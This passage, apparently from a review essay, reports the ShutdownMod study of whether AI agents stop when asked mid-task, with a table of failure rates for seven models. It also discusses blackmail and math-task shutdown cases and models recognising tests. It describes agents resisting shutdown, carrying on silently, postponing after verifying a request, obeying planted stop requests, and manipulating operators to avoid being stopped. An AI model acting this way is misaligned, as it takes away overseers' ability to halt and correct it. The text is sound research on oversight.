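*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers many more situations. The researchers inserted a request to stop into a recording of an agent at work, then observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: bug-fixing tasks, command-line tasks, and real developers' sessions with a coding agent. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a request's signature to confirm that it came from their operator.

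Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on developer sessions. The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and a smaller set in which they planted unauthorized stop requests in files and query results that the agent read. The table gives the results for command-line tasks:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for planted requests (of 32) |
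|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5, made by Anthropic, always stopped when it could check the signature, but carried on in nearly a quarter of tests when it couldn't. It also ignored all but one of the planted requests, so much of its failure to stop may be caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request, but it stopped for most of the planted ones. That also reduces the overseer's control, because anyone can trigger the override.

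Doubt about the sender explains only some of the failures. On developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted." On command-line tasks, 39% of failing responses called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be what caused the behavior. The failure rate also includes some mistakes. In 18.5% of the failures on developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

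In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the failing responses neither refused nor postponed, and the model carried on with the task. A supervisor who searched the logs for refusals would have found fewer than a quarter of these failures.

Because the researchers chose when to insert each request, many came at moments when a real overseer might have had no reason to stop the system. This makes the test closer to Carey and Everitt's stronger sense of obedience, which covers requests that nobody would actually make. But their definition requires a system to comply every time, and no finite test can establish that. Four models had no failures in 3,000 requests each on developer sessions. If the requests were independent, a model that failed once in a thousand would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. The requests came from only 50 sessions, so the evidence is weaker than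 it would be if they were independent.

Models can behave differently in situations they identify as tests. To see how recognizable the tests were, the researchers had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for bug fixes and 0.98 for command-line tasks. For developer sessions they averaged 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The developer sessions are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behavior, although the tested models might detect cues that the other two missed.

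### What the evidence means for the five views

Current forecasts are far too inaccurate to replace waiting for the supervisor. If the purchasing agent detected bad orders as often as Guo and colleagues' trained model detected interventions, with the same rate of false alarms, acting on its forecast would be worth about 2 per order under the payoffs in the off-switch example. Placing every order would be worth 1, and waiting for the supervisor would be worth 7. Yet users preferred an agent that asked only when it expected them to intervene. Because people dislike interruptions, companies may well let agents skip confirmation long before their forecasts are good enough to justify it.

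The low failure rates in *ShutdownMod* are weak evidence of whether a system would try to avoid an override because, as the researchers point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. The math experiment and the blackmail case suggest that some models will act against a shutdown they know is coming, but in both, the experimenters had given the models the information they needed.

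There is even less evidence about deterrence. To test it, researchers would have to vary how reliably an overseer stops bad behavior and see whether the system proposes less of it when the overseer is more reliable. None of these experiments did that. In most of the shutdown tests, the request interrupted legitimate work, so the model had no bad plan to give up.

A system that acts on instructions before receiving them has to predict the important ones. Guo and colleagues' trained model missed 29 of 37 interventions, so a user who relied on it to stop without being told would still have had to step in most of the time. Their working agent asks the user first, which is a safer way to use such predictions, provided the user can still interrupt at other times.

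The models' behavior in the shutdown tests depended heavily on their instructions, and some kept working after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine. This suggests that telling a system to accept shutdown doesn't reliably remove its reason to finish the task. None of the models had been designed to be indifferent to shutdown, so the tests don't show whether utility indifference or a similar design would remove that reason.

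None of these studies measures a system that both predicts its overseer well and uses the prediction to affect whether she intervenes. *ShutdownMod* recommends that future tests let agents influence whether and when someone sends a stop request. Researchers could also give some agents an accurate forecast of their supervisor's decisions and others none, then compare the orders each group submits and how many she halts. If the agents with the forecast submitted fewer bad orders, the prospect of a halt would be restraining them. If they submitted just as many bad orders but she halted fewer, they would be evading her oversight.
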